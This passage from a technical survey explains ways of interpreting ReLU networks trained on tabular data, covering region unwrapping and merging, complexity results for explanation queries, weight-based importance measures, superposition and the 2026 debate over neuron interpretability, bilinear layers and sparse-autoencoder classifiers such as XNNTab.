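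The problem was less severe on smaller networks and datasets. A network with two layers of 20 units, trained on about 400 rows of Boston house prices, unwrapped into 155 models, and 52.9 percent of its regions contained only one row or only one outcome value.

Rearranging the list as a decision tree doesn't help much either. Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, prove that every feedforward ReLU network is equal to a decision tree with a linear formula in each leaf. This tree is hard to read because each cut tests a weighted sum of columns instead of a single column, and a row in the FICO network would have to pass up to 160 cuts. Villani and McBurney also note that finding and storing all the regions remains a challenge.

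They also use the local linear model as a shortcut to exact Shapley values, calculated as for a logistic regression but with a baseline in place of the column averages. The shortcut is valid only if the row stays in its region whichever of its columns are set to their baseline values. Consider a borrower with a repayment of 5 and spare income of 6, and a baseline of 4 for both columns. The shortfall unit is off, so both coefficients are zero and the shortcut gives both columns zero contribution. But setting only the income to its baseline creates a shortfall, because the repayment is still 5. The correct Shapley values, in log-odds, are 0.75 for the repayment and −0.75 for the income. In a network where almost every row has a region to itself, the condition will rarely hold.

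### Merging the regions

A network can have many regions and still compute a simple function. Two neighbouring regions can have nearly the same coefficients, and adding a hidden unit with an output weight of zero creates new regions without changing any prediction. Sudjianto and colleagues found a hint of this in the FICO network, where several of the larger regions had linear models with similar coefficients. These models ranked the few rows in their own regions poorly but did well on the whole table.

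The merging procedure starts with each local linear model in its own cluster. It repeatedly joins the clusters with the most similar coefficients and intercepts, as long as their regions are close together. It then merges clusters with too few rows, for example under 30, into their nearest large neighbour, and fits a new linear or logistic regression to the data in each remaining cluster. Because of this refitting, the result is a new model based on the network's division of the table, and no longer an exact description of the network.

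They repeated the whole process 100 times on each of four datasets. For the two classification tasks, the score is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For the other two tasks, it is the mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Network | After merging | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
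| FICO credit (AUC) | 0.8002 | 0.8050 | 1.6 |
| Two noisy concentric circles (AUC) | 0.9174 | 0.8720 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices (error) | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| A wave of changing frequency (error) | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |

In the FICO run that they show in detail, all 7,423 models merged into one cluster. A single logistic regression did as well as the network, and they conclude that a deep network was unnecessarily complicated for this table. This is useful to know, but a lender could have learned it by starting with a logistic regression. On the synthetic circles data, where the curved boundary does need many pieces, merging lowered the AUC by almost five points.

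Their case study on home lending started with a much smaller network, which had two layers of five units. The original data had a million loans, 55 predictors and a default rate of about 1 percent. They altered the data for confidentiality and balanced the two outcomes by sampling. The network unwrapped into 62 regions, 14 of which had only one row or only one outcome. Merging reduced the 62 regions to three.

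The three formulas make sense to a credit analyst. In the largest cluster, which held about 85 percent of the rows and included both defaults and repaid loans, the credit score and the ratio of loan to property value mattered most. In a cluster where 90 percent of borrowers had defaulted, whether the borrower was already behind on payments mattered most. In a third, where 85 percent had not defaulted, it mattered whether the loan dated from before or after the financial crisis. The comparison table shows the test AUC rising from 0.8316 to 0.8388 after merging, but the text gives 84.29 percent for the original network, which would mean that merging slightly lowered the AUC.

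The merged model still needs the original network to determine which of the three formulas applies to each borrower. The formula explains how delinquency affects the prediction within its cluster, but not why the borrower belongs to that cluster.

Cheng, Na and Li (2026) address this gap in *REALM*. They also consider the exact regions impractical, because a trained network can have a nearly unique on/off pattern for each row. Their method first trains a network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deeper one. It then groups rows with similar patterns in that layer and fits a sparse linear model to each group. A separate logistic regression predicts a row's group from its columns, so a person can read both why the row belongs to that group and how its prediction is made.

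On three tabular datasets (bike rentals, California house prices and forest cover), REALM was more accurate than the other interpretable models tested, but less accurate than an MLP or XGBoost, a popular ensemble of trees. The house-price model needed 150 groups, and the logistic regression was less successful at reproducing the assignments there. Reading 150 linear models is far easier than reading thousands, but it still takes a lot of work.

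### Splitting a formula into paths

One can also split a single local linear model into parts instead of merging regions. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) do this in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* by following paths of connected hidden units through the layers. The simplest path has one unit per layer. Multiplying the weights along it gives a small linear formula, which contributes only if every unit on the path is active. The formulas for all the active paths, plus some intercepts, add up to the local linear model.

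Their worked example has two inputs, two units in the first layer and one in the second. At the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 4$, all the units are on and two simple paths are active:

$$\underbrace{(-x_1 + x_2)}_{\text{first path: } 3} + \underbrace{(-x_1 - x_2 + 4)}_{\text{second path: } -1} + 1 = -2x_1 + 5 = 3$$

$x_2$ cancels out of the unwrapped formula on the right, but the paths show that it has a positive effect through one unit and an equal negative effect through the other. Lim and colleagues consider the combined formula a mixed message and prefer to explain a positive prediction using the first path alone.

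The decomposition contains information that the total does not, but keeping only the first path is inexact and, in this case, misleading. It gives $x_2$ a coefficient of 1, although a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the output at this point. Four layers of 40 units also have $40^4$, or about 2.6 million, paths that pass through one unit per layer. The algorithm works backwards from the output and keeps only the most important units in each layer, up to a limit that the user sets.

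Lim and colleagues tested the method on photographs, not tables. When they added pixels back in order of importance, the network's confidence rose slightly faster with their ranking than with the best of six other methods (a score of 0.936 against 0.928). When they removed pixels instead, two of the other methods did slightly better.

### Asking one question at a time

A rejected applicant doesn't need a complete description of the lender's model. It may be enough to know what would have changed the decision. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked how much computation it takes to answer such questions exactly. They consider models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and three main queries:

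- **Minimum change required:** can changing at most $k$ columns flip the decision?
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most $k$ columns whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever the other columns contain?
- **Counting completions:** if some columns are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for owning a home, 3 for a steady job, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant with only a home and a job has 7 points. Taking away the home leaves 3, so one change flips the decision. Neither the home nor the job guarantees approval alone, but together they do, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs. The lender approves seven of the eight possible kinds of homeowner.

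This lender's model is a perceptron, a weighted sum with a cut-off, like a logistic regression with a 50 percent threshold. The first two queries are easy to answer for a perceptron. One ranks the columns by how strongly they support the decision, then changes or fixes the top $k$. Finding the smallest change is also easy in a decision tree. For each leaf with the opposite decision, one counts the conditions on the path to it that the row does not meet, then takes the lowest count. Doing the same for an MLP would mean going through its regions, and there can be exponentially many.

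Barceló and colleagues proved the following results, including one for the simpler task of checking a sufficient reason that someone has already proposed:

| Query | Decision tree | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
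| Counting completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, such as its square. Computer scientists usually treat such problems as tractable.

An NP problem is a yes-or-no question where evidence for a yes can be checked quickly. For example, if someone claims that changing two particular columns would flip an MLP's decision, one can make the change and run the network. Finding those columns is harder. The NP-complete problems are the hardest NP problems. No known algorithm solves them all in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.

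For coNP problems, a "no" answer is quick to verify given a counterexample. A single row with the same values in the fixed columns but a different decision disproves a claimed sufficient reason. Confirming a correct reason may require ruling out every possible counterexample.

Problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ combine an NP search with a coNP check of each candidate. For example, finding the smallest sufficient reason for an MLP's decision requires searching through sets of columns, and checking even one set is coNP-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Researchers widely believe these are even harder.

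MLPs are hard to analyze exactly because they can imitate any logical formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit $\max(0, 1 - x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$". Combining these two units can reproduce any yes/no formula in a network not much larger than the formula itself. Counting the input rows that such a network accepts then means counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula, which is the standard #P-complete problem.

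Counting is easier for perceptrons than for MLPs, although the table doesn't show this difference. For perceptrons, one efficient algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy, and another can compute it exactly and is fast when the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, neither kind of algorithm exists for MLPs.

Barceló and colleagues also proved that the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. The proof relies on a further assumption from complexity theory and on a limit to how many digits each weight can have. The result has little bearing on the four-layer network from the FICO example.

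### What the hardness results leave open

These are all worst-case results. They imply that no efficient method is likely to work for every MLP, but a particular lender's network may be easy to explain. The difficulty also depends heavily on the size of the answer. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that anyone looking for a small change can try every one. With 35 yes/no columns, there are only 7,175 ways to change up to three, and a computer can run a network that many times almost instantly. Confirming a sufficient reason for an MLP is harder, because the reason must hold whatever values the remaining columns take. If three columns are fixed, the other 32 can take about 4.3 billion combinations of values.

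Real tables contain amounts and ages as well as yes/no columns, and an answer that is quick to compute isn't necessarily one a person can use. Barceló and colleagues use computational complexity to test the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks, and their results support it on most of their queries. They don't claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability.

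Some other models that people consider readable are harder to explain. Ordyniak and colleagues studied decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules where the first rule that applies decides, and decision sets, where the order of the rules doesn't matter. They looked for a sufficient reason from which no column can be dropped, even if a smaller one exists elsewhere, which is a weaker requirement than the one Barceló and colleagues used. Finding such a reason for a single decision tree takes polynomial time, since one can start with all the columns and try removing them one by one. For decision sets and lists, finding one is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any coNP problem, even when every rule is short. A person can read each rule easily, but checking that three facts guarantee a decision requires working out how all the rules overlap.

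Ensembles of trees are just as hard in this respect, even when each tree is small. This comparison matters more in practice than the one with a single tree, because lenders and insurers considering an MLP for tabular data often have a tree ensemble as the alternative.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that the difficulty of explaining a generalized additive model depends on the type of column and on how the model draws its curves. Finding a smallest change or a smallest sufficient reason requires the highest and lowest points of each curve. If each column has only a few possible values, one can try them all, and both queries take polynomial time. Both also take polynomial time for continuous columns if the curves are splines, which are smooth chains of simple polynomials. But if each curve over a continuous column comes from its own small neural network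 or ensemble of trees, finding its peak can be intractable in the worst case. Finding the smallest change is then NP-complete, as it is for an ordinary MLP.

Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time for an additive model with spline curves that predicts an amount. If the same model gives a yes/no decision, computing them becomes #P-complete, because the columns' effects no longer add up once the cut-off is applied. Bassan and colleagues suggest rounding the model's weights or sorting each continuous column's values into a few bins. Either can make some of the hard queries tractable, and many analysts bin their columns anyway.

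The queries also cover every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, so an explanation can fail because of an applicant who could never exist. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) examine the obvious remedy of training a second model to recognize realistic rows and ignoring all others. They prove that how hard an explanation is to compute then depends mainly on this second model. If it is a neural network, finding a sufficient reason can be NP-hard even when the model that makes the decision is a simple tree.

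## Reading the weights and hidden units of trained networks

The FICO network has far fewer weights than there are numbers in its list of exact formulas, so reading the weights directly seems like less work. Researchers have tried to read networks this way since the 1980s. The main obstacle is that many different sets of weights give the same predictions.

### Coefficients and hidden weights

In the analyst's regression, the coefficient of 1.5 means that each additional hundred dollars of shortfall adds 1.5 to the log-odds of default, whatever else is true of the borrower. Two logistic regressions that use the same columns and make the same predictions for every possible row must have the same coefficients. In real tables, though, two columns may nearly duplicate each other, and then very different coefficients can fit almost equally well.

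A hidden weight has neither property. In the one-unit network that computes the shortfall, $w_{11} = 1$ means only that an extra hundred dollars of repayment raises the unit's weighted sum by 1. The effect on the prediction depends on whether the unit is on, on its output weight, and on how any other units use the same column.

Nor do the predictions determine the weight. Let $z$ now stand for $x_1 - x_2$, the repayment minus the spare income, instead of the log-odds. For $|z| < 10$,

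$$\max(0, -z) + \max(0, z + 10) - 10 = \max(0, z)$$

The second unit is always on in this range, so it contributes $z + 10$. Subtracting 10 leaves $\max(0, -z) + z$, which is 0 when $z$ is negative and $z$ when it is positive. If both units have an output weight of 1.5 and the intercept cancels the extra 10, this network makes exactly the same predictions as the one-unit network for anyone whose repayment and spare income differ by less than $1,000.

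But neither unit computes the shortfall. The first computes the surplus and has a positive output weight, so someone who read it alone would conclude that having money to spare raises the risk of default. The second unit cancels that effect and is on for every borrower in the loan table. The two networks' predictions differ for richer borrowers. At $z = -12$ the second unit switches off, the left-hand side equals 2, and the predicted risk is 50 percent for someone with $1,200 more than they need. This difference can't be seen by testing the networks on the borrowers in the table.

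Two simpler symmetries apply to any ReLU network. Renumbering the hidden units doesn't change the network's output, and ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and intercept by 100 and dividing its output weight by 100 doesn't change the output either, because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$ for any positive $c$. A large incoming weight is therefore not a sign of importance. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that such symmetries make direct comparison of weights unreliable, especially between networks from separate training runs.

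Weight decay removes some of this freedom, and would penalize the one-unit version of the shortfall less than the two-unit version. But the numbering of the units is still arbitrary, and training can still end with different weights. A unit's meaning is therefore specific to one trained network and can't be determined from the model's predictions alone.

### Naming the units

Early researchers interpreted individual units anyway, with some success on small networks. The best-known case is the family-tree network, which Hinton (1986) also described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*. The units that people could name partly explained its behaviour. The English and Italian trees had the same structure, and most of the six units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same hidden representation as their Italian counterpart. The network could therefore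 apply what it learned about one family to the other.

Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, used data closer to an ordinary table. Each of the 208 rows was a sonar echo from a metal cylinder or a rock, and the 60 columns held energy readings. When the training and test rows both covered all the angles of approach, average test accuracy rose from 73.1 percent with no hidden units to 90.4 percent with twelve. To interpret a network with three hidden units, Gorman and Sejnowski multiplied the inputs by their weights and grouped the resulting patterns. They related the units to properties of the echo, such as its bandwidth and how it began and died away.

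The sonar network's weights are easier to interpret than those of a lender's network. Neighbouring sonar columns measure neighbouring parts of a signal, so a unit's 60 weights form a curve that an expert can recognize. A lender's inputs, such as age, postcode and income, have no natural order. A label that seems to fit a hidden unit is also weak evidence by itself of what the unit does. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random.

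### Adding up the weights

Instead of naming units, one can use the weights to score the input columns. Garson (1991), in *Interpreting Neural-Network Connection Weights*, divided each hidden unit's output weight among the columns in proportion to the size of their incoming weights. For one hidden layer, column $i$ receives the share

$$G_i = \sum_j \frac{|v_j|}{\sum_k |v_k|} \cdot \frac{|w_{ji}|}{\sum_m |w_{jm}|}$$

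In the shortfall network, Garson's measure gives repayment and income 50 percent each, which seems right. But because it uses absolute values, it can also give importance to an input whose effects cancel out. If we add a third column, such as the branch number, and two more hidden units that copy it, with output weights of 1.5 and −1.5, the copies cancel and the branch number has no effect on any prediction. Garson's measure still gives it two thirds of the importance.

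Keeping the signs solves that problem. The connection-weight measure adds up the products along each route from a column to the output:

$$C_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\, v_j$$

The branch number now scores 0, repayment 1.5 and income −1.5. In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks using simulated data*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) compared this measure with Garson's and other methods then common in ecology. They simulated the data, so they knew the true ranking of the predictors. The average similarity between the true and estimated rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods.

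That result is weaker evidence about networks with strong interactions. If every ReLU unit stays on, the network is a linear regression and $C_i$ is exactly its coefficient, so the measure should do well when the relationships are close to linear. In the two-unit version of the shortfall, the incoming weights are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and the output weights are equal, so both columns get a score of 0. Garson's measure gives the right answer there, though it fails on another network where $C_i$ succeeds.

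### Interactions and trees

Weights can also suggest which columns interact. Two columns can interact inside an MLP only if they meet at some hidden unit, and Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2018) used this in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*. With one hidden layer, their score for a pair of columns is

$$s_{ik} = \sum_j |v_j| \min\big(|w_{ji}|, |w_{jk}|\big)$$

The minimum is there because a unit with a near-zero weight on one of the columns can't do much to combine them. In deeper networks, a product of the later layers' absolute weights replaces $|v_j|$.

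The score is 1.5 for the one-unit shortfall and 3 for the two-unit version, although the interaction is the same. A more serious problem is that columns can meet at a unit without interacting. A network could implement the regression on the raw columns with the always-on unit $\max(0, z + 10)$, which would also score 1.5 despite having no interaction. Tsang and colleagues addressed this by giving each column its own small network, which absorbs the column's individual effect, and adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. On ten synthetic functions with known interactions, this version did about as well as a slower method based on ensembles of trees. On California house prices, it identified latitude and longitude as an interacting pair, which makes sense because neither alone determines a location.

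This gives an analyst a list of pairs to check, and the pairs can go into a generalized additive model as two-column terms. It doesn't reveal the shape of the interaction.

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) introduced Trepan, an algorithm that grows a decision tree to imitate a network without using its weights. An ordinary tree has fewer rows to work with after each split, but Trepan can generate as many artificial rows as it needs and use the network to label them. Its splits can also test whether a row meets at least a given number of conditions, such as two out of three. On four problems, including heart disease and congressional votes, the trees agreed with their networks on roughly 86 to 96 percent of test cases. They were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, but less accurate than the networks.

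Trepan uses only a network's inputs and outputs, so it would treat the one-unit and two-unit shortfall networks alike over the range where they agree. In the remaining 4 to 14 percent of cases, its tree explains a decision that the network didn't make. An exact tree, like the one Villani and McBurney constructed, always matches the network but is usually too large to read.

### Units with several jobs

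Units in larger networks can also be hard to interpret because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic. The leading explanation for them has been the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues (2022) developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network can represent more features than it has units by assigning each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others.

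Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features. It can give them the directions

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad u_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

which point to the corners of a triangle. If only the first feature is present, the stored pair is $(1, 0)$. Multiplying it by each direction gives 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, so the next layer recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two are present together, each comes back at half strength. The scheme therefore works when features rarely occur together, and the first of the two stored numbers then responds to all three features. In higher dimensions there is room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than there are units.

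If networks do this, individual units are the wrong things to name. Researchers usually train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features. But Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even with a perfect list of features, two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them because both pass through the same small set of numbers.

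Superposition may matter less for tabular data than for images. A feature such as a cat is absent from most photographs, but many of the relevant quantities in a table, such as a borrower's age and income, are present in every row and would interfere constantly if superposed.

### Are the units already clean?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread their own evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find the classic examples in InceptionV1, and now blames the network's messy late layers on faults in its architecture and weak tools. In versions with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer were easily interpretable, compared with almost none in the original. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes *MIT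 Technology Review*'s coverage, Cammarata also has a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car unit, attributing it to a V shape common to both.

Units in the language model Qwen3-32B, unlike ReLUs, can have negative as well as positive outputs, and each sign is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of these poles have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Functions that seem unrelated often turn out to have developed from one another. One unit began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one function.

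A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each word fragment to a few of many small MLPs, known as experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' unit activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most units had a single use or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a short description of a unit, another model could distinguish passages where the unit fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. But some units were genuinely polysemantic.

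Critics disputed how widely these findings apply. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, as *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of how a top model works. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) calls for the same tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model must learn on the spot, because explanations matter most when behaviour is unfamiliar.

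*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), another pseudonymous reply, measured how many units 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed per word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is a fair objection to assuming that sparse models are easy to read, since someone still has to read all those units. It doesn't directly test whether each unit has only one function, and inneratom-ai has promised to test the 90 percent figure but has not yet published that test.

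Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a unit's job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One unit in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds the word "John". They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides could be partly right. Features may share space in the stream of numbers that passes between a language model's layers, where compression is most needed, but not in the MLP units, where the resulting noise would do too much damage.

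There is now fairly strong evidence that units in language models are not hopelessly tangled on ordinary text, though the 90 percent figure is still an estimate. But knowing what a single unit measures isn't enough to explain a prediction. In the two-unit shortfall network, one unit measures only the surplus, yet reading it alone gives the wrong idea of how money affects risk.

### The nearest evidence for tables

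Nobody appears to have tested Cammarata's claim on small MLPs trained on real tables. The closest work uses synthetic tables. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) generated a table with 60 columns and rows that fell into 25 clusters. Twenty-five columns identified the cluster, another 25 each determined the outcome in only one cluster, and the last ten were noise. A lender's data would be similar if there were 25 types of borrower and a different column mattered for each type. The MLP had one hidden layer of 4,096 units and was trained without the cluster labels.

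They counted a unit as specialized if its weights lay mostly on the two columns belonging to one cluster. If $w_{jc}$ and $w_{jc'}$ are unit $j$'s weights on those columns, the score is

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{w_{jc}^2 + w_{jc'}^2}}{\lVert w_j \rVert}$$

and the threshold was 0.9. About 3,900 of the ReLU units had a noticeable effect on the output, and 15.7 percent of them passed. Of those, 65.7 percent fired mainly on their own cluster, meaning that it supplied more than half of their total squared activation. So about one active unit in ten was both specialized and selective. That is far more than chance, since random weight directions produced essentially no specialized units, but it leaves most of the network without such a simple reading.

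The figures varied a lot with the type of unit. With gated units, which multiply a ReLU by a second weighted sum, 44.3 percent of the active units specialized, and 95.6 percent of those were selective. In a second experiment, with 50 clusters and columns that no longer matched the clusters one to one, 22.2 percent of active ReLU units specialized, and nearly all of those were selective.

Specialization also helped prediction. The recursive feature machine did about as well as the MLP with one or two clusters, but fell behind as the number of clusters grew. This is because it describes all the rows with one average gradient outer product. However, these clusters were well separated, and real borrowers rarely fall into such distinct groups.

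### Layers with readable weights

Some researchers change the network so that its weights have a definite meaning. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace the usual non-linearity with a product of two weighted sums. If $x$ includes a constant 1 to provide the intercepts, the output is

$$\sum_j v_j\,(a_j^\top x)(b_j^\top x) = x^\top Q\, x, \qquad Q = \frac12 \sum_j v_j\left(a_j b_j^\top + b_j a_j^\top\right)$$

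The symmetric matrix $Q$ fully determines the layer's output. On tabular data, the layer amounts to a regression on every column, every square and every product of two columns, and the off-diagonal entries of $Q$ represent the interactions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues show that two such layers compute the same function only if their matrices are equal, however different their hidden units are. Each function therefore has only one such matrix, which restores the uniqueness that makes regression coefficients readable.

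With many columns $Q$ is large, so Pearce and colleagues split it into eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which gives

$$x^\top Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i^\top x)^2$$

For the plain product $x_1x_2$, this gives $\tfrac14(x_1 + x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1 - x_2)^2$, the same two squared units as in the earlier lecture-note example. The eigenvectors are again mixtures of columns, but the function applied to each is always a square, and no interactions remain between them.

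On images of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were sizeable, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. The top eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. These patterns were clear only with some regularization. Without noise added to the inputs, the eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels, which Pearce and colleagues treat as a useful warning of overfitting.

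On the loan table, a single bilinear unit that computes $z(z + 2)$, with an output weight of 0.375 and an intercept of −3, gives the required log-odds of −3 for groups A, B and C and 0 for group D. But the function is a parabola, so the predicted risk rises again as $z$ falls below −1. A borrower with $400 more than the repayment gets a predicted risk of 50 percent, and one with $600 more gets 99.8 percent. The ReLU network has a better shape for this problem, but an analyst can see the bilinear unit's mistake from its formula before anyone applies for a loan.

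Stacking layers removes much of this advantage. With 20 columns, one bilinear layer has up to 231 distinct coefficients, but two stacked layers produce a polynomial of degree four with up to 10,626. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues can still compare deep bilinear networks without writing out all the coefficients. In one image classifier, their method detected a hidden rule that comparisons on normal images missed. The rule made the classifier answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared. The method shows whether two networks differ, which is easier than explaining how either one works.

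Most of the evidence that bilinear layers work well comes from images and text. Pearce and colleagues found that in language models they matched standard gated layers for the same training time but did slightly worse for the same amount of data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) notes that they sometimes perform worse. They also don't help with an existing model, because *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. This matters little for a lender's MLP, which may train in minutes.

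### Training units to specialize

One can also keep the architecture unchanged and penalize units for responding to the same inputs. Alba and López-Rubio (2026), in *From Latent Space to Training Data*, tried this on very small networks, each with one input column and as many hidden units as training rows, between 3 and 100. Each unit had a bell-shaped response that peaked at one input value, its centre. Over 480 runs, they tested three additions to the loss, alone and together. The first rewarded having a centre near every row, the second pushed the centres apart, and the third penalized units for responding to the same row.

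They measured how well the centres, together with the network's outputs there, reproduced the training data. Rewarding coverage gave the lowest average error at every size, although it improved on ordinary training by only about 10 percent with 30 rows and 2 percent with 100. The penalty on overlap was the most direct attempt to give each unit its own job, but with 30 rows or more it drove essentially every centre outside the range of the data, where the units barely responded to any row and so could hardly overlap. The networks still fitted the data about as well as before, so someone checking only prediction error would not have noticed that the units had become useless as explanations.

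## Sparse autoencoders and probes on networks trained on tables

A layer can contain a readable feature even if none of its units is readable. In the two-unit version of the shortfall network, neither hidden unit computes the shortfall, but their sum minus 10 equals it for anyone whose repayment and spare income differ by less than $1,000. Sparse autoencoders and probes are two ways to look for such combinations across a whole layer. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate features, which people name afterwards. With a probe, a researcher chooses a quantity, then tests whether the layer contains it.

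### From hidden units to dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden representation as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary, which is usually larger than the layer itself. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built one into a classifier for tabular data in *XNNTAB*. For a hidden representation $h$, their version computes

$$s = \max(0,\; Mh + b), \qquad \hat h = M^\top s$$

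Each row of $M$ is one dictionary entry, and $s_j$ measures how strongly a borrower, say, activates entry $j$. The second formula uses the same matrix to rebuild the hidden representation from the active entries. Training minimizes a loss with two parts, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives in its standard form:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |s_j|$$

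The first part penalizes lost information, and the second penalizes active entries. Researchers hope that each entry will then stand for one thing, even where the hidden units are polysemantic.

But neither part of the loss measures whether people can interpret an entry. In the two-unit network, a dictionary that copied the two hidden units would reconstruct them perfectly without helping anyone find the shortfall. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without additional assumptions, no reconstruction loss can reliably separate two features that always occur together. In a table where nearly every borrower with a mortgage also has home insurance, for example, one entry may represent both columns.

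### XNNTab step by step

Elhadri and colleagues call their system XNNTab and build it in five steps:

1. They train an ordinary MLP. Its last hidden layer is $h$, and its output weights $W$ turn $h$ into a score for each class, $Wh$.
2. They train the sparse autoencoder to reconstruct $h$ on the training rows.
3. They freeze everything except $W$ and refit it, so that the classifier predicts from the reconstruction $\hat h$ instead of from $h$.
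4. They merge the two linear parts that remain. Because $\hat h = M^\top s$, the class scores are $W\hat h = (WM^\top)\,s = W's$.
5. They describe each dictionary entry with a rule about the input columns.

After the fourth step, the output is a regression on dictionary entries instead of hidden units, but the MLP's earlier layers still compute $h$.

In the last step, Elhadri and colleagues name each entry. They collect the training rows that activate it most strongly, then use a program called Skope-rules to search for short rules that pick out only rows from this group. Of these rules, they keep the one that covers the most rows. They try five cut-offs for strong activation and use the one that produces rules for the most entries. On the Adult dataset, which contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, one entry gets the rule "capital gain above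 34,569" and another gets "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week".

XNNTab was compared with other models on seven datasets using the macro F1 score. This score balances false alarms against missed cases within each class, then averages over the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost | MLP | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
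| Adult (income) | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Credit-g (loans) | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.693 | 0.700 |
| Spambase (email) | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.948 |
| Covertype (forests) | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Gesture (movement phases) | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Car (evaluations) | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.955 |

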